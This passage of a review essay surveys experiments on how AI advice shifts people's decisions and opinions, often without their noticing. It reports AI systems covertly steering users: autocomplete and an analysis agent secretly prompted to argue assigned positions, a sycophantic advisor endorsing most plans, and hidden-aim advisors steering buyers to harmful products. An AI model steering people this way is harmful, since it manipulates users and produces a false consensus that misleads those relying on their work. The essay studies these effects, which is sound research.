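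The researchers did not ask about ulterior motives, so the last column counts only people who mentioned them unprompted. More would probably have expressed suspicion if asked, though a direct question might have suggested the idea to them. Participants also had no money or relationships at stake, and might have examined the advice more closely if they had.

### When people recognise the influence

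Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) found in *Annie, Are You Okay?* that people's reports can move in the same direction as their behaviour. They asked 240 Americans with some investing experience to rank three anonymous drug companies as long-term investments. Participants saw real market data and a case for and against each company. The researchers had chosen companies that were about equally attractive, and participants' first rankings included all six possible orders.

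Participants then exchanged at least five messages with GPT-5.4, which argued for one of the six rankings. The researchers assigned this ranking without regard to the participant's own choice. For half the participants, the AI connected its arguments to their values and to personal circumstances such as job, age and income. It might tell someone who valued stability that "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". The facts about the companies and the structure of the argument were the same for both halves.

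Of the participants who received these personal arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of those who did not. They also moved closer to the AI's ranking. The average movement rose from 0.98 to 1.48, on a scale where swapping two neighbouring companies counts as 2 and the maximum is 4. Participants' stated likelihood of investing in each company did not detectably change.

People who received the personal arguments also felt more influenced, rating the AI's influence 5.20 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.46 in the other group. Yet they did not rate the AI as significantly more correct, trustworthy or intelligent. A company that tracked only what users thought of its AI would have missed the change in their decisions, though asking them about influence would have given it a hint.

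Less experienced investors showed a similar pattern. They felt more influenced than experienced ones (5.14 against 4.29), and more of them changed their ranking (52.0% against 38.6%). The difference in ranking changes was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

These reports were still only a rough guide to measured influence. Participants whose first ranking was further from the AI's moved more towards it, with a correlation of 0.40, but they did not report significantly more influence. This may be partly because someone who agrees with the AI from the start cannot move closer to it, but may still feel influenced because the AI confirmed their choice.

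The set-up also made influence unusually easy to notice, because participants did not have to remember their previous opinion or work out which arguments had come from the AI. During the conversation, the screen showed their first ranking next to the AI's. The transcript was still visible when they ranked the companies again, and the researchers asked about influence shortly afterwards.

Some participants may also have inferred the influence from the personal details rather than noticing a change in their own thinking. An AI that keeps mentioning your job and income is obviously trying to persuade you. Because the researchers measured felt influence on a seven-point scale, we can't tell from a score of 5.20 whether people overestimated or underestimated the real effect. The ratings show only that reported influence rose when measured influence did.

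The experiment shows that recognising influence does not always prevent it, since the group that felt more influenced also moved more. This need not be a failure of self-control, because an investor may notice that an argument has changed her mind and think that it should have. In this experiment she would have had some grounds for thinking so, since every ranking was defensible.

### When people like the advisor but do not change their behaviour

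In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that participants thought highly of AI advice, but that the advice had no detectable effect on what they did with real money. The experiment had 572 participants, including those who acted as advisors. Those making decisions entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody.

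Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the humans, and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its suggestions. But average donations did not differ significantly, at £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice.

The AI may still have had an effect. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the results are compatible with AI advice having lowered the average donation by about £10 or raised it by £1. Two participants also cut their donations by £73 and £96 after talking to the AI, and increases by others could offset such cuts in the average.

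Unlike in most of the other experiments in this section, the researchers also did not tell the AI which option to favour. When they asked the same model directly how much to donate, it recommended the full £97 in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it named an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the AI adapted to the people it was talking to. It was also sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. It endorsed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors.

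An advisor that mostly agrees with people gives them little reason to change their minds. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an AI can be likeable and convincing without changing decisions, but it can't show how the same participants would have responded to an AI that pressed for a particular amount.

Maier and colleagues also asked participants, "How much did the advice change your mind?" People who had talked to the AI gave slightly higher answers than those who had talked to a human (2.92 against 2.43), although the two groups' donations did not differ significantly. The difference in answers was only just statistically significant. Over a third of the human-advice group did not believe that their advisor was human, and the difference disappeared when the researchers excluded them.

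These answers are weak evidence that people may sometimes credit an AI with more influence than it had. But advice can change a person's reasons for donating without changing the amount. She might plan to donate £30 because it feels about right, learn from the AI how many mosquito nets that would buy, and still donate £30. She could accurately report that the advice had changed how she thought about the decision.

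### Which tasks and measures show a gap

Krügel et al., Rahman et al. and Maier et al. all asked participants about influence itself, and their results differed. Participants underestimated the influence of arguments about the trolley problem. Reported influence rose with measured influence when participants ranked companies, and may have slightly exceeded it when they divided a lottery prize.

The gap between measured and reported influence probably depends partly on whether people had an earlier answer to compare with their final one. In the trolley experiment, participants read the argument before giving any judgment, so they had to imagine what they would otherwise have thought. Participants in the stock and donation experiments had stated a first choice and could check whether they had moved from it. If this explanation is right, the gap should be larger in ordinary work with AI, where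 people often see a suggestion before forming a view, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial usually did.

The type of decision may matter too, because it is more embarrassing to say that a chatbot helped you decide whether you would sacrifice someone's life than to say that it helped you rank three drug companies. Some of the 80% who denied any influence may have noticed it but not wanted to say so. The experiments also used different AI models and worded their questions differently, so comparing them can't separate these explanations. Researchers could separate them by giving everyone the same task and randomly deciding who states a first answer before seeing the advice.

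Ratings of helpfulness, trust and preference more consistently fail to match behaviour. This mismatch appeared in shopping, investing, everyday moral dilemmas and emotional problems. Some people followed advice they rated poorly, and others praised an agent that had steered them towards harm. This is good evidence against relying on staff scepticism to protect against bad AI advice, or on user satisfaction to show that the advice is sound. It is much weaker evidence that people don't know what influenced them, because most of these participants were never asked.

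## Writing with AI: shifted opinions and misremembered authorship

Autocomplete offers words that a writer can accept with a keypress or ignore. Writers give no first estimate from which to measure a change, so researchers randomly assign them assistants that favor different views, or no assistant, and compare the groups' opinions afterward.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. For the rest, GPT-3 suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers secretly added instructions to the model's prompt so that it argued for social media with some writers and against it with others.

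People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue for the position it promoted. In a later survey, 45% of people who had used the positive assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Both shifts in opinion were about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual conventions in psychology.

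The researchers did not ask writers for their opinions beforehand, because people who have stated an opinion may stick to it. They could therefore compare groups but not measure how much any one writer's opinion had changed.

### Autocomplete on political topics

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The paper reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total.

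In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardized tests. One group wrote alone. Another wrote with GPT-3.5, which suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group read a list of AI-written arguments for testing and then wrote without autocomplete. Everyone later rated their own position from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). This question was mixed with others on unrelated topics to hide the purpose of the study.

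The group with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the group that wrote alone. People who had read the list shifted less. About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its words, but their opinions shifted too.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about one of four topics, either alone or with help from GPT-4. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that the suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on fracking and voting rights for felons. Someone who typed "In my view" about the death penalty might be offered the argument that it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

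This time the researchers asked people for their opinions weeks before they wrote the essay, long enough that few would feel bound by their earlier answers. People who wrote with the assistant moved from those answers towards its position, while people who wrote alone did not. The effect appeared across topics and political leanings.

Half a point is a fairly large change for a few minutes of writing, but the researchers measured only short-term effects. The gap of several weeks came before the essay. The experiments therefore can't show whether the new opinions would last a month, or whether daily use of a biased assistant would push people further.

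### What the writers noticed

About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced," according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. Similarly, in the 2023 experiment, only 10% of writers who agreed with their assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed with it, noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

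These answers are good evidence that people missed the bias. Every assistant was one-sided, and when Jakesch and colleagues had people rate a sample of the full-sentence suggestions, 86% of the sample supported the intended side. Some writers may have agreed with "reasonable and balanced" because the suggestions were reasonable, without thinking much about balance, but this is unlikely to explain most of the answers.

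The evidence that people did not notice the influence is weaker because, as in the trolley experiment, many of those who denied being influenced may have been right. In the 2023 experiment, the positive assistant raised the share of people who thought social media was good by only 10 percentage points. By comparison, 34% of writers who agreed with their assistant, and about 20% of those who disagreed, said it had inspired or changed their thinking.

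The 34% and 20% don't establish that people notice influence more readily when it comes from an assistant they agree with, because the researchers worked out who agreed with the assistant by asking people, after the essay, what they had thought before it. The assistant's lean affected those answers too. Some writers may have changed their minds and then remembered having held the new opinion all along, as the students in the busing experiment did. The researchers would have counted them as people who agreed with the assistant from the start.

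### Warnings and debriefings

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether telling people about the bias would reduce its influence. They warned some participants before the writing task and told others immediately after it, but neither reduced the shift in opinion.

This surprised the researchers, because warnings and debriefings can protect people against misinformation. The difference may be that a warning about misinformation gives people a reason to reject a claim as false, whereas a biased suggestion can be true or at least defensible. Learning that an assistant opposes the death penalty does not weaken its constitutional argument or supply the arguments on the other side. A writer could take the warning seriously, check each suggestion, find nothing wrong and still end up with a one-sided set of reasons.

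How blunt the warning was also matters. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, told Scientific American (*AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*) and other outlets that the team had warned people to be careful because the AI was biased. Science News instead compares the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which users see so often that many probably ignore it. If Naaman's description is right, the result weakens the case for laws that rely on notices to protect users.

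Williams-Ceci suspects that warnings might work better if they appeared next to each biased suggestion. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he turns to AI. That would give him an earlier opinion to compare with his later one, though the experiments did not test whether doing this reduces AI's influence.

### Why opinions moved

It seems unlikely that most of the shift came from participants guessing what the researchers were looking for and giving the answers they seemed to want. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they thought the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. The later experiments made the aim harder to guess by adding unrelated questions and separating the two opinion surveys by weeks.

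Participants might still have wanted to look consistent. Someone who has just written five sentences against fracking may not want to tell the same researchers a few minutes later that she supports it. In that case, she would probably return to her old opinion afterward. A survey a month later would help distinguish this from a real change of mind.

Another explanation is that the assistant gave people arguments they had not considered. The group that read a list of arguments shifted less, which suggests that the content of the arguments was not the only cause. But people may have paid more attention to the arguments from autocomplete. A list is easy to skim, and people saw it only before they started writing, while autocomplete suggested arguments throughout the essay and fitted each one to the sentence the person was writing.

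Jakesch and colleagues give another reason to doubt that arguments changed participants' opinions. Participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should build gradually. This is not very convincing, because the assistant could suggest an argument as soon as a writer paused in that first sentence. They also take people's lack of awareness as a sign that some of the influence was subconscious. But a person can consciously weigh an argument, find it good, and still not realise how much it influenced her.

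The explanation that Williams-Ceci favours is self-persuasion, in which people change their opinions because of what they themselves have written. Psychologists have proposed several ways for this to happen:

- People feel uncomfortable when their essay and their opinion conflict, so they adjust the opinion (cognitive dissonance).
- People without a firm opinion infer one from what they wrote (self-perception).
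- Arguments that people have just written about come to mind more easily when someone asks for their view (biased scanning).

The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations. An assistant can change what people write without supplying any of the words, so the results from people who accepted no suggestions don't necessarily count against any of the explanations. Those people also weren't a random group, because participants chose whether to accept suggestions.

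In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated AI assistant, to learn how it influenced them. They played back each session and asked people what they had been thinking when a suggestion appeared. Many had stopped planning their next point and started deciding whether they agreed with the AI's. "I'm not in my head thinking," one said. "I'm reading." Another said that misinformation and hate speech would not have occurred to them without the suggestions. A participant who disliked the assistant's cheerful view of social media wrote rebuttals to it, so its suggestions still determined the topic.

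Interviews like these depend on people's explanations of their own behaviour, which Nisbett and Wilson gave good reasons to distrust. Bhat and colleagues therefore also analysed the topics in 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the positive one wrote more about global connections. Seeing suggestions on a topic also predicted writing about it, even apart from the suggested text people accepted. That result is harder to interpret because autocomplete continues what the person has already typed, so someone who starts writing about loneliness will see more suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between assistants avoids this problem because the researchers assigned them at random.

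*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) notes that studies disagree about whether an assistant's bias passes into what people write. It cites work by Baumler and Daumé III in which people's stories stayed stereotypical even when the AI suggested words that contradicted the stereotype. Those suggestions were single words, which leave less room for an argument than a 24-word phrase.

### Judgment while writing

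The interviews also help explain why writers felt in control. They could reject or edit anything, and one denied being influenced "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions." But a writer who can turn down any suggestion still doesn't decide which ones appear. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but exercised judgment on only one side's arguments, accepting a series of suggested criticisms because they "weren't wrong."

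Other writers seem to have deferred to the assistant. Two participants said they read the suggestions carefully at first, came to trust the assistant, and then began accepting sentences without reading them to the end. In the 2023 experiment, the fastest writers' posts leaned furthest towards the assistant's side. This may be partly because accepting suggested text saves time. But posts by people who spent four to six minutes writing also leaned significantly towards that side, so haste can't be the whole explanation.

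Most writers put some work into the suggestions. Bhat and colleagues calculate that people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. They estimate that people spent at least 37 to 42 seconds of a roughly four-minute session evaluating suggestions.

### Remembering whose idea it was

Zindulka and colleagues tested whether writers would later recognise the AI's contribution, which an opinion survey can't show. The 184 participants, from the United States and the United Kingdom, each came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the ocean, and then wrote a sentence explaining each idea. They did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot. When they used the chatbot, they had to paste in its text and could only delete parts of it, so the researchers had a clear record of where each idea and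 sentence came from.

About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 that they had never worked on. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had produced the idea alone or with AI, and then did the same for the sentence. Fewer than 10% had guessed that the follow-up would test their memory of earlier work. These are the estimated chances of a correct answer:

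| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had written their own sentence about an AI idea, they claimed about 62% of those ideas as their own, which is worse than the 50% error rate expected from guessing. This fits Perfect and Stark's finding that people often claim ideas they have improved. People also made the opposite mistake. When the AI had written the sentence, they credited it with about 36% of the ideas they had thought of alone.

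Many participants may have inferred the source of an idea from the sentence, which was the only part the researchers showed them again. They may have assumed that an idea was theirs if the sentence sounded like their own. This gives the right answer whenever both came from the same source, so the 79.3% in the bottom row may reflect inference as much as memory. A statistical model used to separate memory from guessing supports this. It estimates that people remembered the source of an idea for only 39% of the items they recognised, compared with 62% for the source of a sentence.

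People gave little sign of knowing when they were wrong. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 for AI ideas they had written up themselves, close to the 85 for work they had done entirely alone. For those AI ideas, they were if anything slightly more confident when they were wrong.

The task was harder than remembering one important report, because participants produced 40 small ideas in a single session and had no reason to keep track of them. Many of the ideas, such as using eco-friendly materials, were also ones a person could easily have thought of without AI. But people at work may have to say where an idea came from after months instead of a week. Unlike the participants, they could check a saved chat, but they would do so only if they suspected that their memory might be wrong.

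### Signing text that the AI wrote

Forgetting can't explain why people don't credit AI for text they have just watched it produce. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to make four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and post them on a website. Participants wrote one postcard themselves. For the other three, they edited an AI draft, chose one of three AI texts, or took the single AI text they were given.

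Participants mostly felt that the AI's texts belonged to the AI. But for each type of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI when they filled in a blank author box. Most gave only their own name. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect.

In a second study, 96 people chose the author from a list that included "AI" and "GPT-3", and 71 of them credited the AI, many more than in the first study. The two studies had different participants, and ChatGPT came out between them, so the list may not be the only reason for the increase. Still, people probably type their own name into an empty author box out of habit, whereas they can see from a list that AI is an acceptable answer. Some people in other studies may likewise have failed to mention AI because the questions gave them no obvious place to do so.

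Each participant in the second study also received a postcard supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. Of the 96 participants, 79 credited a human writer, eight more than credited the AI. Draxler and colleagues conclude that people are less willing to credit AI than a person. They report a very strong statistical result, which is hard to reconcile with such a small difference.

The reasons participants gave suggest that few thought they were deceiving anyone. In the first study, 17 of the 30 thought that labelling AI-assisted text should not be mandatory. Some people in the two studies described AI as a tool, like a word processor, and others worried that the recipient would think they had not made an effort. How strongly people felt that a text belonged to the AI correlated only weakly (0.24) with whether they credited the AI.

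Leaving AI uncredited on a postcard doesn't mislead the reader much, because the name mainly shows who is sending the greeting. Few friends would feel cheated to learn that someone else wrote it. People promise more when they sign a professional recommendation, so they might be more careful about crediting AI there, or have more reason not to.

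## Trials with professionals: analysts and clinicians

Professionals usually have training that should help them judge advice. Two trials from October 2026 tested how far AI influences them. One was Anthropic's trial with data analysts. In the other, intensive care doctors chose treatments for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

### The farming cooperative

Greenfields, the fictional cooperative in the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, offered its members a voluntary advisory service, and about 40% had enrolled. The board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. It wanted to see productivity rise by about 3% to 4% but had not said how to measure productivity.

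Farms had decided for themselves whether to enroll, so the enrolled farms might have done better even without the service. Analysts had to choose a way of dealing with this, and they faced several other choices too. Turner reproduces the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per dollar of operating costs |
| Method of comparison | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time (difference-in-differences) | Compare the farms' productivity directly, adjusting for other differences |
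| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms that produce more count for more |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | End it |

Each option is defensible. For example, yield per dollar would expose a service that raised harvests only by getting farmers to spend more, while yield per hectare doesn't change with the price of fertilizer. Each choice could change the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese press report. Analysts could also recommend a one-year trial of the service.

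All the participants knew Python or R and had passed a test on causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. Ninety percent rated themselves proficient or expert, although just under a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. They spent about an hour working with Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, and submitted an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

The researchers flipped a separate coin for each decision and each analyst, and put the results in a prompt hidden from the analyst. KIberblick reports that the prompt instructed the agent to argue for its assigned options, but also to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other option. Two analysts with the same data could therefore have agents that argued for the same measure of productivity but different options on every other decision.

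### What the coin flips changed

The 86% rate at which participants chose the option the agent favored covers only the four analytical decisions. For these, Herdağdelen and colleagues also compared how often analysts chose an option when the agent argued for it and when it argued against it. The difference averaged 72 percentage points. If analysts would otherwise have split evenly between hectares and dollars, about 86% would choose hectares with an agent that favored hectares, and about 14% with one that favored dollars.

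Some of these analysts had no view until the agent gave them one. But those who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 7% of the time when it agreed, so few of them would have switched just from second thoughts while working through the data. This comparison covers a minority of the decisions, since the agent usually gave its view before the analysts had taken a side.

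Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference to the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report. With only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from experience, but it makes strong protection unlikely on questions like these.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its lean raised the share of analysts who made a given recommendation by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). By that stage analysts had their own estimate and a threshold to compare it with. If an analyst had estimated a benefit of 7%, an agent that favored ending the service would have had to argue against her own number. The researchers also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their estimate. The share who did so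 rose by 23 points, which was also not significant (p = 0.110). Effects of this size could be real, but a trial of 50 people is too small to tell.

The agent had already helped produce the estimate, though. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict whether each analyst would recommend extending or ending the service, using only the coin flips for the four earlier decisions. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. With at most 50 recommendations to predict, the difference is about ten people, so the 82% is a rough figure. But it fits the task, in which the four choices determined the estimate and the estimate largely determined the recommendation. A board member who questioned the analyst only about her recommendation would miss most of the agent's influence on it.

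### How the analysts explained their choices

Some of the 77% who repeated the agent's arguments may have thought of them independently, but coincidence is unlikely to explain the answers that matched its wording almost exactly. Only 15% mentioned the agent.

The 52% who called the recommendation more their own than the agent's may have been right. The direct effect on the recommendation was small, so many of them probably made that last decision largely for themselves, though they started from an estimate that the coin flips had influenced. An analyst can be right that the decision was hers without knowing that different coin flips would have led her to the opposite one.

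*Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that six participants guessed that the trial was about AI's influence on people. None suspected that anyone had told the agent which side to take. According to KIberblick, participants who followed the agent's lean on every decision were as confident in their recommendation as the rest, so a client could not have used the analysts' confidence to tell which reports depended most on the agent.

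### Limits of the trial

The trial used a single task and synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not the subject. Wright points out that experienced farmers might have been less willing to follow the agent. That seems likely for some of the decisions. Someone who has spent years comparing harvests probably has an opinion about yield per hectare before opening a data file, whereas an analyst who has never worked on a farm may welcome a suggestion.

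The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from picking whichever analysis gives the most striking result. Late registration weakens that safeguard, but it is unlikely to explain a 72-point difference between randomly assigned groups. It would matter more for a borderline result, and the borderline results in this trial were not significant.

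A more serious limit is that the researchers told the agent to take sides, an instruction most people's agents don't have. When the researchers ran the agent without that instruction, it still chose the same five options in 91% of the runs, so it has a strong lean of its own. But choosing an option when working alone is different from arguing for it to a person, and an agent without the instruction might mention the alternatives more readily. The 86% is best read as a measure of how far an honest advocate can move professionals who don't know it is one. How much an ordinary agent would have moved the same people remains unknown.

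### Better work, and the same lean

Eleven of the 61 analysts the researchers recruited chose to work without AI. Six of those 11 (55%) produced analyses with serious flaws in method or code, compared with three of the 50 (6%) who used the agent. The analysts without AI took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent.

The researchers did not assign these groups at random. Analysts who turn down AI may differ from the others in skill, or in how much they care about a paid task, so the agent may not have caused the whole gap. Still, the gap is large, and having analysts work without AI to protect their independence may make their work worse.

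Another small study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), was less favorable to delegation. In it, 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more expertise tended to split the task into parts and check the agent's output, and they finished less. Participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may have delegated more because they had to.

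Iqbal's result can be reconciled with the finding that experience made no reliable difference in Anthropic's trial. Expertise helps people find mistakes, such as a comparison that ignores how enrolled farms differ from the rest. It may help less when both options are sound and there is no mistake to find. KIberblick similarly argues that a code reviewer who looks only for errors will pass an analysis that follows the agent's lean at every step, because nothing in it is wrong.

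### Whether this is ordinary learning

Alex Imas, a behavioral economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, called the result classic subconscious manipulation, according to 新智元. That seems too strong, because the agent gave its arguments openly and the analysts could read them, dispute them or ask for the other side. Professionals often pick up arguments from colleagues and textbooks and rarely say where they got them. If an analyst has never thought about operating costs, hears why they matter and switches to yield per dollar, she has learned something true. If she uses the argument again next year without mentioning the agent, most people would say she is drawing on experience.

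The objection is right about the argument but less convincing about the decision. The coin flips pushed analysts toward opposite options, so as a group they can't have been learning which option was better. Many of those who chose dollars after hearing about costs would have chosen hectares if they had heard about fertilizer prices instead, because they treated the one good reason they had learned as decisive.

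They did this partly because they heard only one side. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and on many decisions the analysts didn't ask. Colleagues can be one-sided too, but people usually know which methods a colleague prefers and can ask someone else. A judge knows that a lawyer is arguing one side and allows for it. The analysts had no reason to allow for bias because they thought the assistant was neutral.

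The honesty instruction was also a large part of why this looked like learning. Without it, one-sided advice can lead people to choices that no good argument supports. Sabour and colleagues gave some advisors in their experiment a hidden aim, and the harmful options included a product that did not exist and one that locked the buyer into a subscription, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Those participants were not professionals choosing between two sound methods, and an analyst might well have spotted an imaginary product. But someone who accepts the first good argument she hears depends on the advisor to offer only honest arguments.

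IT之家 reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest changing agents so that they give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Either change would bring the conversation closer to what people normally mean by learning, though the trial tested neither.

### Many experts with the same agent

As a side effect, the coin flips kept the analysts' reports different from each other. If each agent's lean is random, about half the reports will use hectares and half dollars, and a board that reads several of them will see that the measure is open to dispute. Ordinary use has no coin flips, and an agent with a consistent lean of its own would push all the reports the same way.

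If ten analysts work separately and, without AI, each is equally likely to choose either measure, the chance that at least eight choose hectares is about 5%. If all ten use an agent that favors hectares and each follows it 86% of the time, the chance rises to about 85%. Most of the agreement would then come from the agent, but the reports don't mention it, so the board could reasonably take at least eight of ten signed reports favoring hectares as strong support for that measure. The effect would be smaller if an agent without instructions argued less forcefully than the one in the trial, as it might.

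Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that "apparent consensus" may come from the model rather than from independent judgment, and they count AI safety research among the work at risk. Reviewers who use the same model to check an AI system could agree that it is safe because they all started from the model's assumptions. Anthropic raised a similar concern in its report on an early 2026 survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, noting that AI's analytical choices could influence what people collectively believe about society and the economy.

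*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested whether users could restore some variety to AI coding agents' results by telling the agents what they think. The agents estimated whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a question that many teams of human researchers had already answered from the same data. An earlier reanalysis had found that the human researchers' own beliefs about the question were a major reason their results differed. When the prompt gave two agents an anti-immigration belief, their estimates hardly moved, from -0.008 to -0.007 standard deviations.

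In one way this is good, since few people want an agent that adjusts its estimates to suit the user's politics. But two researchers who disagree about immigration, and who might have reached different results on their own, could now get the same estimate from the same agent. Disagreement between human teams is often a sign of bias, but readers can also learn from it that the data allow more than one answer. They lose this information if everyone's analysis follows the agent's choices.

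AI agents can have biases of their own that depend on the subject. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) measured what agents believed about several topics, then gave them identical numbers presented as evidence on different topics. In all three domains, agents most often reached a positive conclusion when it fitted their earlier beliefs, and least often when it conflicted with them. Taking earlier beliefs into account can be rational, as when an analyst doubts a surprising result. But a colleague can ask the analyst what she expected to find, whereas people rarely ask an agent or write down its answer.

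Human experts also share assumptions, because they read the same textbooks and learn from the same teachers. A shared preference for one method does little harm when that method is better, or when the report explains how the alternative would change the result. The risk is greatest for decisions like those at Greenfields, where both options are defensible, the choice affects the conclusion, and the report presents only one option.

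### Doctors treating sepsis

The analysts' task at Greenfields had no best answer, so the trial can't show whether the agent improved or worsened their decisions. Medical studies can often test this, and some have found that automated advice worsens the judgments of even very good doctors. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer tool that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the tool. Six people is a very small group, but the result is a reason to doubt that skill alone protects doctors from bad advice.

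In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a harder medical decision. Doctors treating sepsis often have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers' AI system looked up 100 similar past patients and recommended the treatment with the lowest in-hospital death rate among them.

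The researchers first tested the system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations looked better overall than what the patients' doctors had done, but this advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as those with many abnormal clinical signs, where doctors would most want help.

They then asked 228 intensive care doctors in the United States to choose treatments for patients in written descriptions of six real, complex cases. More than 90% of the doctors had at least five years' experience in intensive care. Each saw four to six cases and chose treatments for the next four hours from a list of 14 to 16. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to one type of AI advice and withheld the advice on one randomly chosen case, to see what doctors did unaided. Five specialists who had not seen the AI's output had already rated every treatment for every patient.

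| AI advice | Doctors chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No type of advice made decisions significantly better or worse than no advice, although the single recommendation came close (p = 0.077). The researchers had thought that less direct advice might leave doctors more room for their own reasoning, but doctors who received options to avoid did significantly worse than those who received a single recommendation.

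Adding alternatives may not fix one-sided advice. Doctors who saw the AI's list of options to consider chose one of the listed treatments far more often than unaided doctors did, even when the list was poor (17.8% against 1.8%). Some were frustrated by conflicting suggestions that the AI presented with similar confidence. But the AI gave no arguments for its options, so the trial did not quite test an agent that makes the best case for each side.

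### Influence without copying

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself, but it still influenced their choices. They chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for unaided doctors. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations, so some doctors were probably relying on advice they should have rejected.

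Other doctors moved towards the recommendation without adopting it. Sivaraman and colleagues placed the treatments on a grid of fluids against vasopressors and called a treatment "adjacent" if it was one step from the recommended one. An adjacent treatment might use the recommended amount of fluid but add a vasopressor. When the advice was poor, the share of doctors who chose an adjacent treatment rose from 25.5% to 38.8%. When the advice was good, it fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. The rise was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes was.

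One of the cases was Margaret Kim, a 63-year-old with a kidney infection and very low blood pressure. Doctors who saw the AI's recommendation for her were 24 percentage points more likely than unaided doctors to choose a conditional plan, in which they would start a vasopressor only if she did not respond to fluid. Conditional plans were not among the AI's options, so a doctor it influenced to choose one was not copying its recommendation. The size of the increase is uncertain because each case had only about 40 unaided doctors.

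The researchers' explanation is that disagreeing with a recommendation made the doctors look at the patient again. A few doctors described something like this, including one who spent more time on the case because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision." But only seven of the 158 who left comments wrote that the AI had made them think harder or reassess the case.

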